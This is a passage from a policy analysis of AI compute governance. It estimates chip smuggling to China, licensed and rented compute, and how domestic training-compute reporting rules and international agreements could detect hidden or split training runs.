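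Trade statistics suggest smuggling on a much larger scale. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded importing $3.8 billion of servers from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded exporting only $0.6 billion. At about $17,700 per H100-equivalent, the price implied by the Super Micro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy around 180,000 H100-equivalents from Malaysia alone. Mismatched trade figures can have innocent causes, such as two customs services classifying the same goods differently, and Epoch AI claims only that the pattern is consistent with smuggling.

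If the tolerance is stated as a rate, Epoch AI's yearly figures are the most useful part of its work. Its median estimate of smuggled compute tripled from 159,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025. The number of smuggled chips rose by only about two thirds, from 169,000 to 280,000. The rest of the increase came from smugglers moving to Nvidia's newer and faster Blackwell chips. A customs service that counted only chips would have badly underestimated the growth in smuggled compute.

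### An inspection with nothing missing

Inspecting the buyers ought to replace some of this guesswork. The Super Micro prosecution suggests how inspections could instead produce false reassurance.

This is the March 2026 case, mentioned earlier, in which three men allegedly misled inspectors with dummy servers. FDD's *Exposure of Major Chinese-Linked Chip Smuggling Operations Shows Limits of Industry Self-Policing* (2026) explains that all three had connections to Super Micro Computer, an American server maker that one of them, Yih-Shyan Liaw, co-founded. Prosecutors allege that servers worth $2.5 billion went to a pass-through company in Southeast Asia and that most of them then went on to China. The only specific figure they give for servers reaching China is $510 million worth, which they say arrived in April and May 2025. Fortune (2026) reported in May that Liaw had pleaded not guilty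 and that the case did not name Super Micro itself.

The alleged scheme also involved forged documents, according to BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling*. Epoch AI puts the purchases at about 80,000 chips, enough to fill 10,000 servers with eight chips each. Suppose dummies had replaced half of these servers. An auditor who counted servers would still find all 10,000 and report full compliance, even though 40,000 chips were gone.

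A clean audit is therefore weak evidence unless the auditor tests something that a dummy server can't imitate, such as electricity use. At the power draw Sastry and colleagues give for H100s, 80,000 working chips would need over 100 megawatts, while empty cases would need none. Prosecutors allege that the pass-through company didn't have the capacity to store or use the servers it was buying. Someone who compared its orders with its buildings might have noticed this without opening any servers.

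Comparing import records with a count of installed chips can also help detect smuggling. Megaspeed, a cloud provider based in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025, according to Bloomberg reporting quoted by Epoch AI. Nvidia's own count across Megaspeed's sites found the equivalent of about 86,000. The count alone would not have revealed the gap of about 50,000. Nobody has proved where those chips are, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of them went to China.

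Even a successful investigation usually comes too late to keep the chips out. Epoch AI notes that smuggling is easier to detect than to intercept, because one arrest can expose years of earlier deals. Prosecutors can use those deals as evidence, but the chips are still running in China. Chips that could prove their location would give an earlier warning. This is the idea behind the Chip Security Act, a bill the House Foreign Affairs Committee (2026) advanced in March.

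BIS is also short of money. It had about $55 million a year for export enforcement, while CNAS estimates that smugglers in just three reported cases probably made about $140 million in profit.

### What would halving the smuggling achieve?

ChinaTalk has estimated all four terms of the sum. Its total is about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval from 1.8 million to 4.8 million. The last column of the table gives an illustrative calculation of how much the total would fall if one term halved and the others stayed the same.

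| Source of compute | Median (H100-equivalents) | Range | Fall in total if halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic production | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million | 16% |
| Licensed imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | 8% |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million | 8% |
| Rented foreign capacity | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million | 18% |

Halving the smuggled stock would remove 226,000 H100-equivalents and leave China with about 2.6 million. With Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggling instead of ChinaTalk's, halving it would cut China's total by 11%, or by 5% and 20% at the two ends of Epoch AI's interval. A government that doubled the effectiveness of its anti-smuggling work would therefore reduce China's total modestly, and probably by less than if it halved the rentals.

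ChinaTalk compares these numbers with Epoch AI's estimate of the world total, 20 million H100-equivalents. On that basis, China has access to about 14% of the world's compute. It would have 12% without any smuggled chips and 20% with 1.6 million of them, the top of Epoch AI's interval. Even at 20%, China would lack access to most of the world's compute, but its share would be two thirds larger than with no smuggling.

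The 8% may understate what smuggled chips are worth. H100-equivalents measure peak speed, and ChinaTalk considers it an open question whether Chinese chips reach their advertised speeds. CNAS found that only two of 22 notable models developed exclusively in China by 2025 were trained on Chinese chips. If a domestic chip is worth half its rated speed for training, and chips rented abroad are useless for it, halving the smuggled stock would reduce China's training capacity by 17%.

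On the other hand, Nvidia won't service a smuggled cluster, and many of the chips arrive in small lots. Epoch AI's estimate of 660,000 is about as much compute as xAI, a leading American laboratory, had at the end of 2025. But one seller told the New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and 300 H100s would take about 26 years to complete a run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP at the working speed assumed earlier. The danger from smuggled chips depends on whether anyone in China can gather enough of them in one place, and the estimates of the total contain almost no information about that.

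The example also overstates what enforcement can achieve, because officials can only slow additions to the stock already in the country, not halve it. Halving the flow Epoch AI estimates for 2025 would keep out about 240,000 H100-equivalents a year.

ChinaTalk checked its total by asking a second analyst to work backwards from what Chinese companies need to train and run their models. He also got about 2.8 million, but ChinaTalk says it is confident only to within an order of magnitude, mostly because so little is known about smuggling and rentals.

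### Chips that China can buy

Licensed sales could grow faster than smuggling ever has. According to The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026), the Commerce Department approved the sale of 879,000 AI chips to Chinese companies from December 2025 to May 2026, out of 3.4 million that exporters had asked to ship. The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. These records are normally confidential, but the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee used a legal power to release them in November.

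The computing power of the 879,000 approved chips depends on the mix of models, so their number should not be added directly to China's total. The approved chips include Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X, and the January policy also covers less advanced models. An H200 counts as about one H100-equivalent, because its improvements over the H100 are in memory. The H20, a slower chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, counts as about 0.15. The approved chips would amount to nearly 880,000 H100-equivalents if they were all H200s, more than Epoch AI's median for all smuggling through 2025, and about 130,000 if they were all H20s.

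Approved chips also haven't necessarily been delivered. *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (Mathur, 2026) notes that the released records list the large orders for Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance as "not shipped", and Nvidia says it has stopped sending H200s to China. Some licensed chips were evidently delivered, since RTTNews' *U.S. Approves 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026) mentions $2.4 billion in quarterly revenue for Nvidia from licensed sales to China. At $25,000 a chip, that would be about 96,000 chips, a ninth of the number approved. The American government can look up the licensed supply for those months in its own files, but to outsiders it could plausibly be 100,000 chips or several times that.

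The January rule contains one explicit ratio. An exporter must certify that its shipments of a given chip to China will be no more than 50% of its shipments of that chip to customers in the United States. The cap applies to each model separately, so it doesn't count Chinese chips, rented chips or smuggled ones. It could slightly reward diversion, since a chip sold for American use and then smuggled out would still count as a US shipment and raise China's limit by half a chip.

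The Biden administration had planned a blunter limit on chips that reach China through other countries. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs Loaded Assumptions in US AI Policy* (2025) describes the caps in the administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which would have let each country in a large middle tier import about 50,000 H100s' worth of advanced chips between 2025 and 2027. Such a cap would also limit smuggling through each country, because a country can't pass on more chips than it receives. Megaspeed alone reportedly imported more than twice that number of chips. But the Trump administration never enforced the rule and has now formally rescinded it.

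Its replacement, which took effect on 19 November 2026, relies on licences. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence, although American-headquartered recipients are exempt if they report monthly. Commerce chose these countries because it sees a higher risk of diversion there. Licensing should make it harder to set up a large front company, since officials can ask questions before the chips leave. But officials can't tell from a licence whether chips that arrived legally are still there a year later, and smugglers may move to countries that aren't on the list.

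### Chips that China can rent

The largest item in ChinaTalk's estimates is compute that Chinese companies rent abroad, which involves no shipments to China. A Chinese company that can't import an advanced chip can pay a data centre in Malaysia to run its work on one. ChinaTalk's median estimate for this rented compute is about 1 million H100-equivalents. It is ChinaTalk's least certain figure because it includes a guess at how much rented compute nobody has found. The four big American cloud providers all declined to say what share of their capacity serves companies based in China.

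National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains how renting computing time to Chinese companies became a normal business. In October 2023, BIS banned exports of advanced chips to third countries if they were "for an entity" with headquarters in China, but did not make clear whether the ban applied when a Chinese company only rented computing time on the chips. Data centres multiplied in the region. As late as April 2026, Epoch AI described such rentals as generally permitted. BIS now maintains that the 2023 rule prohibited them from the start. If so, a large part of China's compute breached a rule that almost nobody thought applied.

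The November rule removes the ambiguity. Suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that they know will provide a company based in China with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a BIS measure of chip speed. This is equivalent to about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At the working speed used earlier, 750 H100s would take more than ten years to complete a run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP.

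This limit applies separately to each data centre or group of linked ones, so Chinese companies could still rent some compute without breaking it. If a hundred unlinked data centres each rented slightly less than the limit to a Chinese company, the total would be about 75,000 H100-equivalents, or 7% of ChinaTalk's estimate for all rentals. Even with this gap, the rule could remove most of the rented term if data centres and suppliers obeyed it.

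It is harder to judge whether the rule will do so. Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) notes that BIS will review applications case by case, so the rule isn't a ban, and that existing operators have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses which products or videos to show people. The same chips can train other models, so a verifier would have to know what the customer is running. Still, there are early signs of an effect. Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms* reports that the Chinese developer Moonshot AI cancelled a $150 million contract to lease Nvidia chips.

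A data centre can end a rental that proves to be a mistake, but a chip smuggled into China will keep working until it wears out or becomes obsolete. ChinaTalk also suggests that China can't use rented chips for large training runs because of the delay in communicating with distant data centres. That seems doubtful if the chips are all at one large site, since the heavy traffic in training passes between chips in the same building. Delay matters more for a run spread over several sites.

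### Do strict controls speed up China's own chips?

So far we have assumed that each of the four terms can change without affecting the others. The main objection to strict controls is that the terms are linked. If China can't buy foreign chips, its companies will buy Chinese ones, which gives Chinese chipmakers the money and experience to improve. *Nvidia, AMD to restart AI chip sales to China* (Hawkins, 2025) reports that Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, called the controls a "failure" that had fuelled the rise of Huawei. Huang had a commercial interest in saying so, but some American officials came to a similar view. According to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*, they concluded that selling China the H200 while withholding newer chips could slow its push for self-sufficiency without giving up the American lead.

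The objection depends on how large the substitution is and how soon it comes. Suppose that strict controls keep out 500,000 H100-equivalents a year. In response, Chinese factories make 200,000 more than they otherwise would have in the first year, 400,000 more in the second, and so on. After three years China has lost 1.5 million foreign H100-equivalents and gained 1.2 million domestic ones. The gain matches the loss after the fourth year, and from the fifth China has more than it would have had without the controls. Someone could still favour these controls if they expect the next three years to decide the contest in AI, but not if they expect it to last twenty.

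Defenders of the controls reply that Chinese factories can't expand so easily. In 2025 Epoch AI judged Huawei's supply insufficient for training frontier models, because the chips were scattered among many developers and often defective. The chip analysts at SemiAnalysis found that Huawei's production in 2024 and 2025 also depended on a stockpile of foreign-made dies, the pieces of silicon that contain a chip's circuits, from TSMC. The four-term sum counts those chips as domestic production, but a stricter control on foundries might have stopped them. The November rule tightens this kind of control.

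This reply may not hold for long. SemiAnalysis also forecast that SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, would soon have enough capacity to replace TSMC's dies. ChinaTalk's estimate of domestic production is already twice its estimate of licensed imports, at least on paper.

A better reply is that China wants its own chips whatever the United States does. After Washington allowed H20 sales again in July 2025, Beijing restricted the imports. When the H200 became available, Chinese regulators considered requiring buyers to show that they were also investing in Chinese chips. If Beijing intends to protect its chipmakers anyway, selling China more American chips would increase its licensed compute without reducing its domestically produced compute by much.

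The licence applications suggest that Chinese chips were not an adequate replacement for American ones by early 2026. Exporters requested permission to sell China 3.4 million American chips in six months. That number probably exaggerates demand, since applicants may ask for more than they expect to get, but requests on that scale still suggest that Chinese companies wanted far more compute than Chinese factories could supply.

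## How much compute can escape a domestic licensing or reporting rule?

Unlike an export control, a domestic rule on large training runs fails if even one run above its threshold goes undetected. If forty-nine developers report their runs and a fiftieth secretly trains a model above the threshold, the unreported model may be the most dangerous of the fifty.

The tolerance therefore limits the size of each unreported run but not the number of runs. Under a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, a thousand developers could each do an unreported run of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP without breaking the rule, for a total of 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP.

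### What the laws require

The EU's AI Act has the lowest threshold, and the American laws start at ten times as much compute. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. According to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. It must also evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

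| Law | Threshold | Status | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | Duties apply since August 2025 | Notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce risks, report incidents |
| California's SB 53 | 10<sup>26</sup> operations | In force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Takes effect in January 2027 | Similar to California's |
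| US Executive Order 14110 | 10<sup>26</sup> operations | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 | Report large training runs and large clusters to the federal government |

These laws require developers to tell the government or the public certain things about a large model, but none requires a licence to train one. The difference affects how quickly a regulator must find an unreported run. Officials enforcing a licensing rule need to find an unapproved run before it ends so that they can stop it. Under a reporting rule, finding the run a few months later is still useful, because the company and its staff remain within reach of the courts.

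Executive Order 14110 also required companies to report any cluster capable of more than 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second with, as Ansari notes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), networking above 100 gigabits per second. At the H100's peak 16-bit speed, the computing threshold equals about 100,000 chips. A cluster just below it could still have completed a run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in about a month, so reporting clusters could not replace reporting the runs themselves.

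Ansari finds that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom all rely on compute figures that developers report themselves, and that none of them has an independent technical way to check those figures. In principle, a dishonest developer could hide a run of any size until someone consults another source.

### Splitting a run among cloud providers

Developers who rent chips leave a record with their cloud provider, which charges by the hour and so knows roughly how much computing each customer has bought. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), Egan and Heim proposed that providers identify their largest customers, much as banks must. Providers would measure a customer's size by total operations, which they can work out from the chip-hours on the bill. Ansari adds that the provider could issue warnings at set fractions of the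 legal threshold without looking at the customer's data or code. Executive Order 14110 contained a basic version of this scheme for foreign customers of American clouds.

A developer can try to evade the scheme by splitting one run among several providers, so that each sees only a piece. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) compares this to "structuring", in which money launderers break up a large payment to stay below a bank's reporting limit. A provider can fairly easily spot a run split among its own data centres, but providers can't spot one split between them unless they combine their records.

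Suppose that each of k providers reports only those customers who use more than R. A developer could use up to R at each provider without appearing in any report, so

largest unreported run = k × R

With ten providers and a legal threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, R must be no higher than 10<sup>25</sup>. *Governing Through the Cloud* similarly concludes that, with a well-chosen threshold, a developer would need more than ten providers to get around it, and that this number would rise as training runs grew.

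The formula also has to account for time. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests that providers report each customer's total FLOP to the American government twice a year. If the count restarted from zero after each report, a developer who spread a run over 18 months would get three allowances at each provider. The table illustrates how low the reporting threshold would have to be. It converts FLOP into money at $7 million per 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, a figure that Erben and colleagues cite.

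| Providers used | Half-years used | Line needed to catch 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | Customer's spending at that line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | $7 million |
| 10 | 3 | 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | $2.3 million |
| 50 | 3 | 6.7 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP | $470,000 |

The EU's threshold would require a line ten times lower in each row. In the last row, providers would have to report every customer who spent about $47,000 in half a year, and most of them would have nothing to do with frontier AI.

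If providers pool their records by sending customer totals to one place, and the totals carry over from one report to the next, an official can add up all the compute a customer has used and compare it with the legal threshold. A customer could then no longer hide its total by splitting work among providers, but a developer with five shell companies would still look like five customers. Providers therefore need to find out who ultimately owns each customer, which is the hardest part of checking customers' identities in banking.

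Ansari quotes an example of splitting from RAND, an American research institute. Training BLOOM, an open language model from 2022, took about 5.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, which someone could in theory present as 58 separate runs of 10<sup>22</sup>. A rule that judges every job separately therefore sets no limit on the size of the finished model. But the 58 is only the result of a division, not evidence that anyone could train BLOOM in 58 disguised pieces without losing efficiency, or that a cloud provider would fail to connect 58 jobs from one customer. BLOOM is also far too small to fall under any of the laws in the table. A run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would need 10,000 such pieces.

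*Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) describes how a developer might split up training. The easiest method is to train in stages, passing a partly trained model from one account or provider to the next. The developer loses little because the technical work hardly changes. Alternatively, several providers could each train a copy of the model simultaneously and periodically combine what the copies have learned. Experiments with this method cut communication about 500-fold, but used only four servers of eight H100s each. Ansari mentions start-ups that have since trained models across continents, though these are still small, at up to 10 billion parameters. A developer could also disguise training as another kind of work.

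They conclude that detection is "probably both feasible and practical". Cloud providers already record how many chips a customer uses, for how long, and how much data goes in and out. Detection doesn't have to be perfect. They assume a developer wants to finish within 18 months, and count the rule as effective if evading it would take three years or more, since the frontier would have advanced by then.

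This conclusion depends on providers sharing their records, and the paper acknowledges that they do so only in part. The paper also assumes that fewer than ten providers can host frontier training. That may be true of a whole run, but a developer could split the run among ten providers. At the working speed used earlier, each would have to supply about 3,200 H100s for ninety days, and more than ten companies can do that. The case for detection is therefore good if providers pool their records but fairly poor otherwise.

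### Checking what a developer declares

Erben and colleagues distinguish between a developer who reports a run but understates its size and one who doesn't report it at all.

To check a declared run, they would have the developer estimate its size in two ways. The hardware estimate uses the conversion formula given earlier. The other estimate uses the design of the model:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

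Parameters are the model's internal numbers, and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and four more to update the parameters.

Even estimates from honest figures don't match exactly. Across 23 models, the two methods differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, and the study treats only a gap of more than tenfold as implausible. But a developer could understate its compute without using any of that margin. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and took about 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP to train on 16,384 H100s. If another developer trained an identical model and wanted to declare less than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, it could divide both the number of tokens and the number of days by four, and the two estimates would agree as well as they did before. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that comparing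 a developer's own figures can't detect fraud.

A regulator needs at least one figure that the developer doesn't control. The study suggests using energy records and cloud providers' data. Cloud data gives an upper limit on the size of a run, because it shows how much computing the customer bought but not how much of it went into one model. This data is less useful when the developer and the cloud provider belong to the same company.

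The study suggests detecting undeclared runs by identifying large cloud customers, keeping a map of large clusters, and protecting whistleblowers. Regulators could also estimate training compute from models' test scores and investigate models that perform unusually well for their declared size. This check is suggestive at best, since the developer may have found a more efficient method, and such methods keep appearing.

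Special hardware that logs what each chip does would catch more, but according to the study, it isn't available yet. The study also describes how the AI Act could still cover a model that escapes its compute threshold, because the Commission can classify a smaller model as a systemic risk based on its capabilities.

### What counts as training?

A developer may escape a rule without hiding chips or lying about them if the rule doesn't count what the chips were used for. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* reports that no agreed standard exists for measuring training compute. Most estimates include only the final run of pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns from a large body of data. The AI Act also counts later fine-tuning and generating synthetic data (training examples produced by another model).

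Erben and colleagues propose counting computation if it directly changes the final model's parameters, or if it produces training material that depends on the model's current state. AlphaGo Zero, which learned the game of Go by playing against itself, used about 540 times as much compute to work out each move as to learn from it. A rule that counted only the learning would have excluded nearly all of the program's compute. The proposal's second condition would include the self-play.

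But it would leave out several other things:

- **Discarded experiments.** The study treats these as contributions to general knowledge.
- **Reusable synthetic data.** The study compares it to an ordinary dataset, while admitting that the AI Act's recitals list it among the things that count.
- **The training of a "teacher" model.** In distillation, a new model learns to imitate a teacher. The study would count the cost of running the teacher but not of training it.
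- **Parts of a combined model.** If a developer joined ten models of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP each into one, the study would normally count 10<sup>25</sup> and not 10<sup>26</sup>. It acknowledges that developers could exploit this.

*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) argues that excluding discarded work lets developers omit substantial parts of a project, and it supports counting distillation teachers. A hypothetical project illustrates how much compute such exclusions could leave out: 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP for the final pre-training run, 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> for fine-tuning, 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> for synthetic data, 4 × 10<sup>25</sup> for discarded experiments, and 9 × 10<sup>25</sup> for training the teacher.

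| What the rule counts | Total | Above 10<sup>26</sup>? |
|---|---|---|
| Final pre-training run only | 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> | No |
| The above and fine-tuning | 8 × 10<sup>25</sup> | No |
| The above and synthetic data | 1.1 × 10<sup>26</sup> | Yes |
| Everything | 2.4 × 10<sup>26</sup> | Yes |

The second and last rows differ by 1.6 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. The developer would need about 51,000 hidden H100s running for ninety days to do that much extra computation. Under a favourable accounting rule, it can use the same chips openly and legally.

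The narrower count is reasonable because the threshold is meant to indicate how capable a model is, and a failed experiment adds little to that. But exemptions also make dishonesty harder to prove. An auditor of the hypothetical project would find 2.4 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP of activity and a declaration of 8 × 10<sup>25</sup>. The developer might have correctly left out exempt work, or part of the "discarded" work could have gone into the model. A regulator could reduce this problem by requiring developers to report every category of compute and applying the threshold to only some of them.

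### What a domestic regulator can do that a foreign one can't

A domestic regulator can get a court order to enter a building, whereas nuclear inspectors need the state's cooperation. Erben and colleagues note that the Commission can demand technical documents from developers, including figures for training compute, training time and energy use. American authorities can use subpoenas for the same purpose. These powers make lying riskier, because false figures have to match bills, emails and the testimony of employees who may not want to break the law.

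Employees may be the best source of information, because a frontier training run needs many people. Suppose each person who knows about a hidden run has an independent 2% chance of reporting it. The regulator would have about a 10% chance of hearing about the run if five people knew, and an 87% chance if a hundred did. People's decisions to report are probably not independent, since loyal colleagues tend to influence one another. Still, it is easier to protect a whistleblower from an employer than from a hostile government. EU whistleblower rules already apply to breaches of the AI Act, and SB 53 also protects whistleblowers.

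The AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of a developer's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, while SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation. Suppose a company with a turnover of 20 billion saves 5 million by not reporting a model, and keeps the savings even if caught. The maximum European fine would be 600 million, so a detection probability of just under 1% would deter it. A single Californian fine wouldn't deter it even if detection were certain. California would have to rely on repeated fines or on the company's fear for its reputation.

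Few companies can afford frontier training, which also helps, since a regulator can get to know ten companies well. This advantage may weaken. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts between 103 and 306 models above the EU's threshold by the end of 2028. One company can produce many models, so the number of developers would be smaller, but could still be more than a regulator can follow closely. For this reason, Erben and colleagues recommend raising the EU's threshold to 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, and want it to capture only the ten to twenty most advanced models.

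### Does a domestic rule need special chips?

All this suggests that a domestic regulator can manage without chips that report on their own use. Seferis and Fist make roughly this argument for rented compute, where most of the necessary records already exist. Software can also sort the jobs in those records by type. According to Ansari, classifiers have identified AI training with 95% accuracy, although nobody has systematically tested them against customers who try to fool them. The argument seems right for a developer who rents chips from cloud providers in its own country, provided that the providers pool their records, but it is much weaker in three other situations.

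A developer with its own data centres has no outside provider to keep independent records. The largest companies are in this position, and a forbidden run could be a tiny share of their total compute. A company with a million H100-equivalents could perform 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in about three days, using less than 1% of its yearly capacity. Comparing electricity bills with declared work would not be accurate enough to reveal such a run. The regulator would need trustworthy logs of individual jobs or an employee willing to report the run. Chips that recorded these logs themselves would help, though a regulator could first try placing auditors inside the few companies concerned.

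Jurisdiction limits a government's access to records from foreign clouds. Erben and colleagues report that about 75% of data centres are outside Europe, so the EU would need other governments' help to get most cloud records. The EU can still question a foreign developer who wants to sell in Europe, but it might never learn of a model that the developer uses only internally.

The United States is better placed because its companies run many of the world's clouds, but its legal powers have been uncertain. ChinaTalk's *Can BIS Control the Cloud* describes a proposed rule that would make American providers report certain training runs. The rule set no explicit compute threshold and mentioned only models with "at least tens of billions of parameters". IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, an analysis of a bill that has passed the House, argues that BIS needs new legislation to secure its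 authority over cloud compute. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), the bill would make possible rules requiring providers to verify that their buyers and end users were unrestricted or licensed. None of this would help a regulator whose country's developers rent from a foreign provider that keeps no records or won't share them.

Finally, someone might use chips without the owner's permission. Identity checks don't work against a thief using a legitimate customer's account, because every record shows the customer's name. At the price used earlier, a run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would add about $70 million to the customer's bill, which most customers would notice. Theft spread across many accounts would be less obvious, as would theft from a large company's own cluster, because the company isn't billed for using it. A chip that required authorisation for large jobs could stop a thief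 who hadn't also stolen the authorisation.

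## How much hidden compute would let a state break out of an agreement?

No court can order a government to stop a training run, so when a state breaks an agreement to limit AI, the other members have to respond themselves. Breakout time is how long a state would need to reach a forbidden capability once it decides to break the agreement. Warning time is how much of that period remains when the other members find out. If a forbidden training run takes ten months and inspectors discover it after six, the warning time is four months.

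### The one-year figure in the Iran deal

Breakout time became famous through the 2015 nuclear deal, in which Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in exchange for relief from sanctions. American officials estimated that Iran could have made enough weapon-grade uranium for one bomb in two to three months before the deal, and that it would need at least a year under it. These estimates covered only the time needed to produce the uranium at sites inspectors knew about, and turning it into a working weapon would have taken longer.

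Two limits produced most of that year. Iran had installed about 19,000 centrifuges but could enrich uranium with only 5,060, all of its oldest type. It could also keep only 300 kilograms of low-enriched uranium, down from about 10,000. As a rough illustration, making a bomb's worth of weapon-grade uranium from natural uranium takes about 5,000 units of enrichment work, and one of the old centrifuges does a little less than one unit a year, so 5,060 of them would need about a year. The stockpile limit mattered because low-enriched uranium has already had roughly two thirds of that work done, so with 10,000 kilograms Iran could have skipped most of the enrichment.

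Critics complained that the one-year figure ignored secret sites. Iran had begun building both of its enrichment plants, at Natanz and Fordow, in secret, and an undetected third plant would have made the figure meaningless. Inspectors could ask to visit a suspicious site, but Iran could drag out a dispute over access for up to 24 days. The limits were also temporary. President Obama acknowledged in 2015 that by about the thirteenth year of the deal, the breakout time would shrink almost to zero.

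The estimate also depended on the deal lasting. The United States left it in 2018, Iran then gradually exceeded the limits, and by 2024 American officials put the breakout time at one or two weeks.

### How many hidden chips are too many?

A state could break an AI agreement secretly, by training on chips that the inspectors don't know about, or openly, by withdrawing and using its declared chips for the forbidden run. Better detection helps against secret violations but does almost nothing about open withdrawal, because the state isn't hiding anything. The other members' protection against open withdrawal depends on where the state's chips are, whether anyone else can switch them off, and limits on how many it has.

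The earlier method of dividing a run's total by the days available also gives the tolerance for a secret violation, except that the others now have to stop the run, as well as find it, before it finishes. If the run needs C FLOP, detection takes D days from the start of training and the response takes another R days, then

hidden chips ≤ C / (FLOP per chip-day × (D + R))

The table applies this to H100s at the working speed used earlier, 3.5 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP per chip-day. Both the table and the formula are illustrations, not published standards.

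| Forbidden run | Most hidden H100s if D + R is 60 days | If 180 days | If 365 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | 480 | 160 | 79 |
| 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | 4,800 | 1,600 | 790 |
| 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | 48,000 | 16,000 | 7,900 |
| 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP | 480,000 | 160,000 | 79,000 |

Shortening the response by a month raises the number of hidden chips an agreement can tolerate as much as shortening detection by a month. If inspectors take 60 days to detect a violation and diplomats take another 120 to act, halving the response time raises the tolerance for a run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP from 16,000 chips to 24,000.

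The table depends on several assumptions, most of which favour the verifier. One is how fast the chips work. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) assume that a cheat trains in 8-bit arithmetic at 50% utilisation, which they call "realistic but optimistic". At that speed an H100 does about two and a half times as much work a day as it does in the table, and the 180-day limits fall to about 6,500 chips for 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP and 65 for 10<sup>24</sup>.

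The formula also assumes that detection is certain by day D, which no inspector can guarantee. If each month of training instead carries an independent 20% chance of discovery, as in the earlier example, the average wait for discovery is five months. With a 30-day response, D + R then averages 180 days, and the table seems to allow 16,000 chips. But the chance of finding the run within those five months is only about 67%. A verifier who wants a 90% chance needs a little over ten months and can tolerate only about 8,500 chips.

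The formula understates the risk of detection in one respect, though, because it counts time only from the start of training. Inspectors might notice a state acquiring, installing or powering its hidden chips before then. A state that hid its chips before the agreement existed would avoid much of this risk, which is why Scher and colleagues want governments to track down existing chips as well as new ones. They expect the United States and China each to assume that the other is hiding some.

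### Four proposed limits

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose the strictest of the limits compared here. They would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and require written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the data centre for runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Some models built by 2025 had already exceeded the upper limit, including DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train. They chose a low number because nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous, and because better algorithms will make models of any given size more capable.

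*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes a "Compute Pause Button", a set of controls that would let governments halt large training runs. Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison of proposals lists its ban at 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, but the original paper mentions that figure only as a ceiling often cited in regulatory proposals, above which a run would get closer scrutiny.

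The other two proposals are much more permissive. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, *A Narrow Path* (2025), by Miotti and colleagues, would ban runs above 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP and require licences above 10<sup>25</sup>. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) would also set a hard cap at 10<sup>27</sup>, to be adjusted as needed, and would make developers report the compute behind every model above 10<sup>25</sup>.

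| Proposal | Ban above | Approval, licence or report above | Hidden H100s tolerable for a banned run, with D + R = 180 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP | 160 |
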